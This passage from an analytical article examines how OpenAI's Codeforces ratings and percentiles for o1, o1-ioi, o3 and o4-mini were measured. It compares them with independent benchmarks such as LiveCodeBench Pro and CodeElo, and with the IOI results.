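The ten submissions probably raised o1's rating. People can also resubmit, but they have to decide when a program is ready and whether another attempt is worth the penalty. OpenAI's approach was also much more lenient than the majority vote behind the 83% on the AIME, because only one of the ten programs had to be correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, ten independent submissions will include a correct one 65% of the time.

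In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the rating of a later OpenAI model, o4-mini at medium effort, rose from 1,793 with one attempt per problem to 2,334 with ten. The gain for o1 may have been different, and human contestants are also allowed more than one attempt. But a user who asks o1 for one program should not expect the performance of a contestant rated 1,673.

The result also depends on how the ten programs are chosen. For o3, a learned scoring function chose them from 1,162 attempts. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct program first. OpenAI mentions no such selection for o1, and the paper introduces selection methods as an addition to a later system, so o1's ten submissions were probably ordinary attempts.

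Using the full tests helped o1 a little. A person usually stops once a program passes the pre-tests, even if it then fails the full tests, but the model could keep submitting until a program passed everything. OpenAI replies that Division 1 pre-tests are usually strong and that few submissions failed before one passed. Its results for o3 support this, since o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems with the first submission.

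Speed could matter more, because a model can work on every problem at once, which OpenAI acknowledges is an advantage over people. Using median human scores removes much of this advantage but not all of it, since a person must still fit every solution into the same few hours. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ignoring typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. If OpenAI ignored typing speed for o1, the corrected rating would be about 1,370 to 1,470, which is somewhere between the mid-70s and the mid-80s in percentile terms on Zheng and colleagues' scale.

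OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade. Models tend to be bad at such problems. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini at high effort 2,116 overall but only around 1,500 on interactive problems. The omission probably helped o1's result, but only slightly, because it was one contest of thirteen.

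The choice of division worked against the model. Zheng and colleagues calculated separate ratings for ten models in each type of contest:

| | Div. 4 (easiest) | Div. 3 | Div. 2 | Div. 1 | Div. 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 2,052 | 2,091 | 2,174 | 2,040 | 1,840 |
| o3-mini | 1,646 | 1,923 | 1,597 | 1,537 | 1,492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,502 | 1,522 | 1,191 | 1,319 | 1,055 |
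| Average of ten models | 1,422 | 1,456 | 1,146 | 1,174 | 1,111 |

The average model scored about 280 points higher in Division 3 than in Division 1. Eight of the twelve contests in OpenAI's list for o3 were combined rounds that start with easy problems, and the average model scored even lower in these than in Division 1. A developer who wanted a higher score would have chosen the easier divisions.

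The choice also makes o1's rating less precise, because very hard contests are a poor way to measure exactly how good a weaker contestant is. The other four contests were pure Division 1 rounds, which are for people rated 1,900 or more. In one of them, even the easiest problem was rated 1,700, so a contestant with o1's rating would fail to solve it more than half the time.

### Percentile of whom?

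OpenAI compared the models with active Codeforces participants, a self-selected group that includes many students training for competitions. This group does not represent the public or professional programmers. OpenAI's post on o1-mini accurately describes the group as "programmers who compete on the Codeforces platform".

The Codeforces user 123gjweq2 published a distribution of ratings for 2024 that covers 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests, including one in the previous six months. The median rating was 1,143, and a rating of 1,900 was at the 94th percentile. These figures fit reasonably well with OpenAI's claim that a rating of 1,673 is at the 89th percentile.

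The percentile is less certain for weak models, because many beginners and people who tried the site once or twice have ratings near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but in Zheng and colleagues' results, a model rated 804 beat 29% of contestants.

OpenAI's own percentiles also seem slightly inconsistent. It placed o1-mini's rating of 1,650 at the 86th percentile and o1's 1,673 at the 89th, a large gap for 23 points. A commenter in a launch-week Codeforces thread started by sberens noted that OpenAI's research post cited a five-year-old Codeforces blog post for its percentiles, which may explain the gap. In one old breakdown by rating band, updated in 2021, the band starting at 1,600 begins at the 86th percentile, and the band starting at 1,800 begins at the 93rd. Interpolating between them gives 89 for o1 but 88 for o1-mini, so OpenAI may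 have used the bottom of the band for o1-mini. This is a guess based on matching numbers, and the difference is small.

Doing well against these competitors also doesn't translate directly into ordinary software work. Codeforces problems are short, self-contained puzzles. OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks with several files each. o1 solved 63.9% of them on the first attempt, only about 3% more than o1-preview, although o1's Codeforces rating was 415 points higher.

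### The version trained for the olympiad

OpenAI's research post also gives a Codeforces result for a third model, o1-ioi, which is easy to confuse with the results for o1-preview (62nd percentile) and o1 (89th). OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). This model had a Codeforces rating of 1,807 and beat 93% of competitors. The Decoder attributed both figures to o1 itself.

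o1-ioi's rating rose further, to 2,092, when OpenAI discarded programs that failed each problem's example tests. The full selection method raised it to 2,214, the 98th percentile.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions for each, the same as the human contestants. It chose its submissions from 10,000 candidate programs per problem. It scored 213 out of a possible 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile.

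A system that used much the same method was thus at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but slightly below the middle at the IOI. Much of the difference is due to the stronger field at the IOI. Arpa compared contestants' Codeforces ratings with their IOI results and found a median rating of 2,082 among bronze medallists and 2,469 among gold medallists.

OpenAI also reported that o1-ioi scored 362 points, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, when it could make 10,000 submissions per problem. This is not a gold-medal performance, because no human contestant gets that many submissions, but it is evidence that the model's attempts included good solutions.

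### Outside checks

CodeElo, an independent benchmark from January 2025, tested o1-mini by submitting its programs to Codeforces, with up to eight attempts per problem. It rated the model 1,578, close to the 90th percentile, while OpenAI reported a rating of 1,650 and the 86th percentile. The ratings are close, given the different contests and numbers of attempts. CodeElo's lower rating has a higher percentile because the two percentiles are based on different comparison groups.

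CodeElo's result strongly supports OpenAI's o1-mini result and indirectly supports o1's, since OpenAI measured the two models only 23 points apart. The check is incomplete because CodeElo also allowed repeated attempts, and Zheng and colleagues criticise it for using archived problems, which a model might have seen in training.

Codeforces users tried o1-mini within a day or so of the launch. One person in the sberens thread gave it five problems rated 1,600, and it solved three on the first attempt. A contestant rated 1,650 would solve 2.9 of them on average. The problems were already public, and five is a very small sample. A problem-setter in the same thread reported that o1-mini had failed two problems from the middle of a Division 2 contest, but thought that OpenAI had been "true to their words".

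Several commenters wanted to see the model compete live, and one said that only consistent performance at that level in live contests would convince them. On 14 September 2024, two days after the launch, the founder of Codeforces prohibited this in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024). Contestants may use AI to translate a problem or complete minor pieces of code, but may not give it the problem and ask for a solution. The rule applies to rated rounds, including to unofficial participants. o1 and o1-mini appear to have no official live-contest rating.

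Problem-setters also began to design problems that would be hard for the models. chromate00, the main author of Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2), published a report on how the round's problems were changed during testing to make them harder for AI, mainly o1. Zheng and colleagues later found that the ratings of three strong models fell sharply in recent contests, with o4-mini at high effort dropping from above 2,300 to around 1,900. They suggest that problem-setters may be choosing problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, although changes in contest style could also explain the drop. If problem-setters are doing this, o1's rating applies to contests written before they had much reason to.

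### Later ratings

In February 2025, OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2,724 for an early version of o3, which put it at the 99.8th percentile, and estimated that it would rank among the top 200 active participants. o3 also scored 396 points on the 2024 IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold. It did so within the normal limit of 50 submissions, whereas o1-ioi had needed 10,000 to pass the threshold.

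Testing conditions still mattered at this higher level. OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini, which had several attempts per problem and could run its code before submitting it. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini one attempt and no tools, and even at high effort its rating was 2,116, about 600 points lower.
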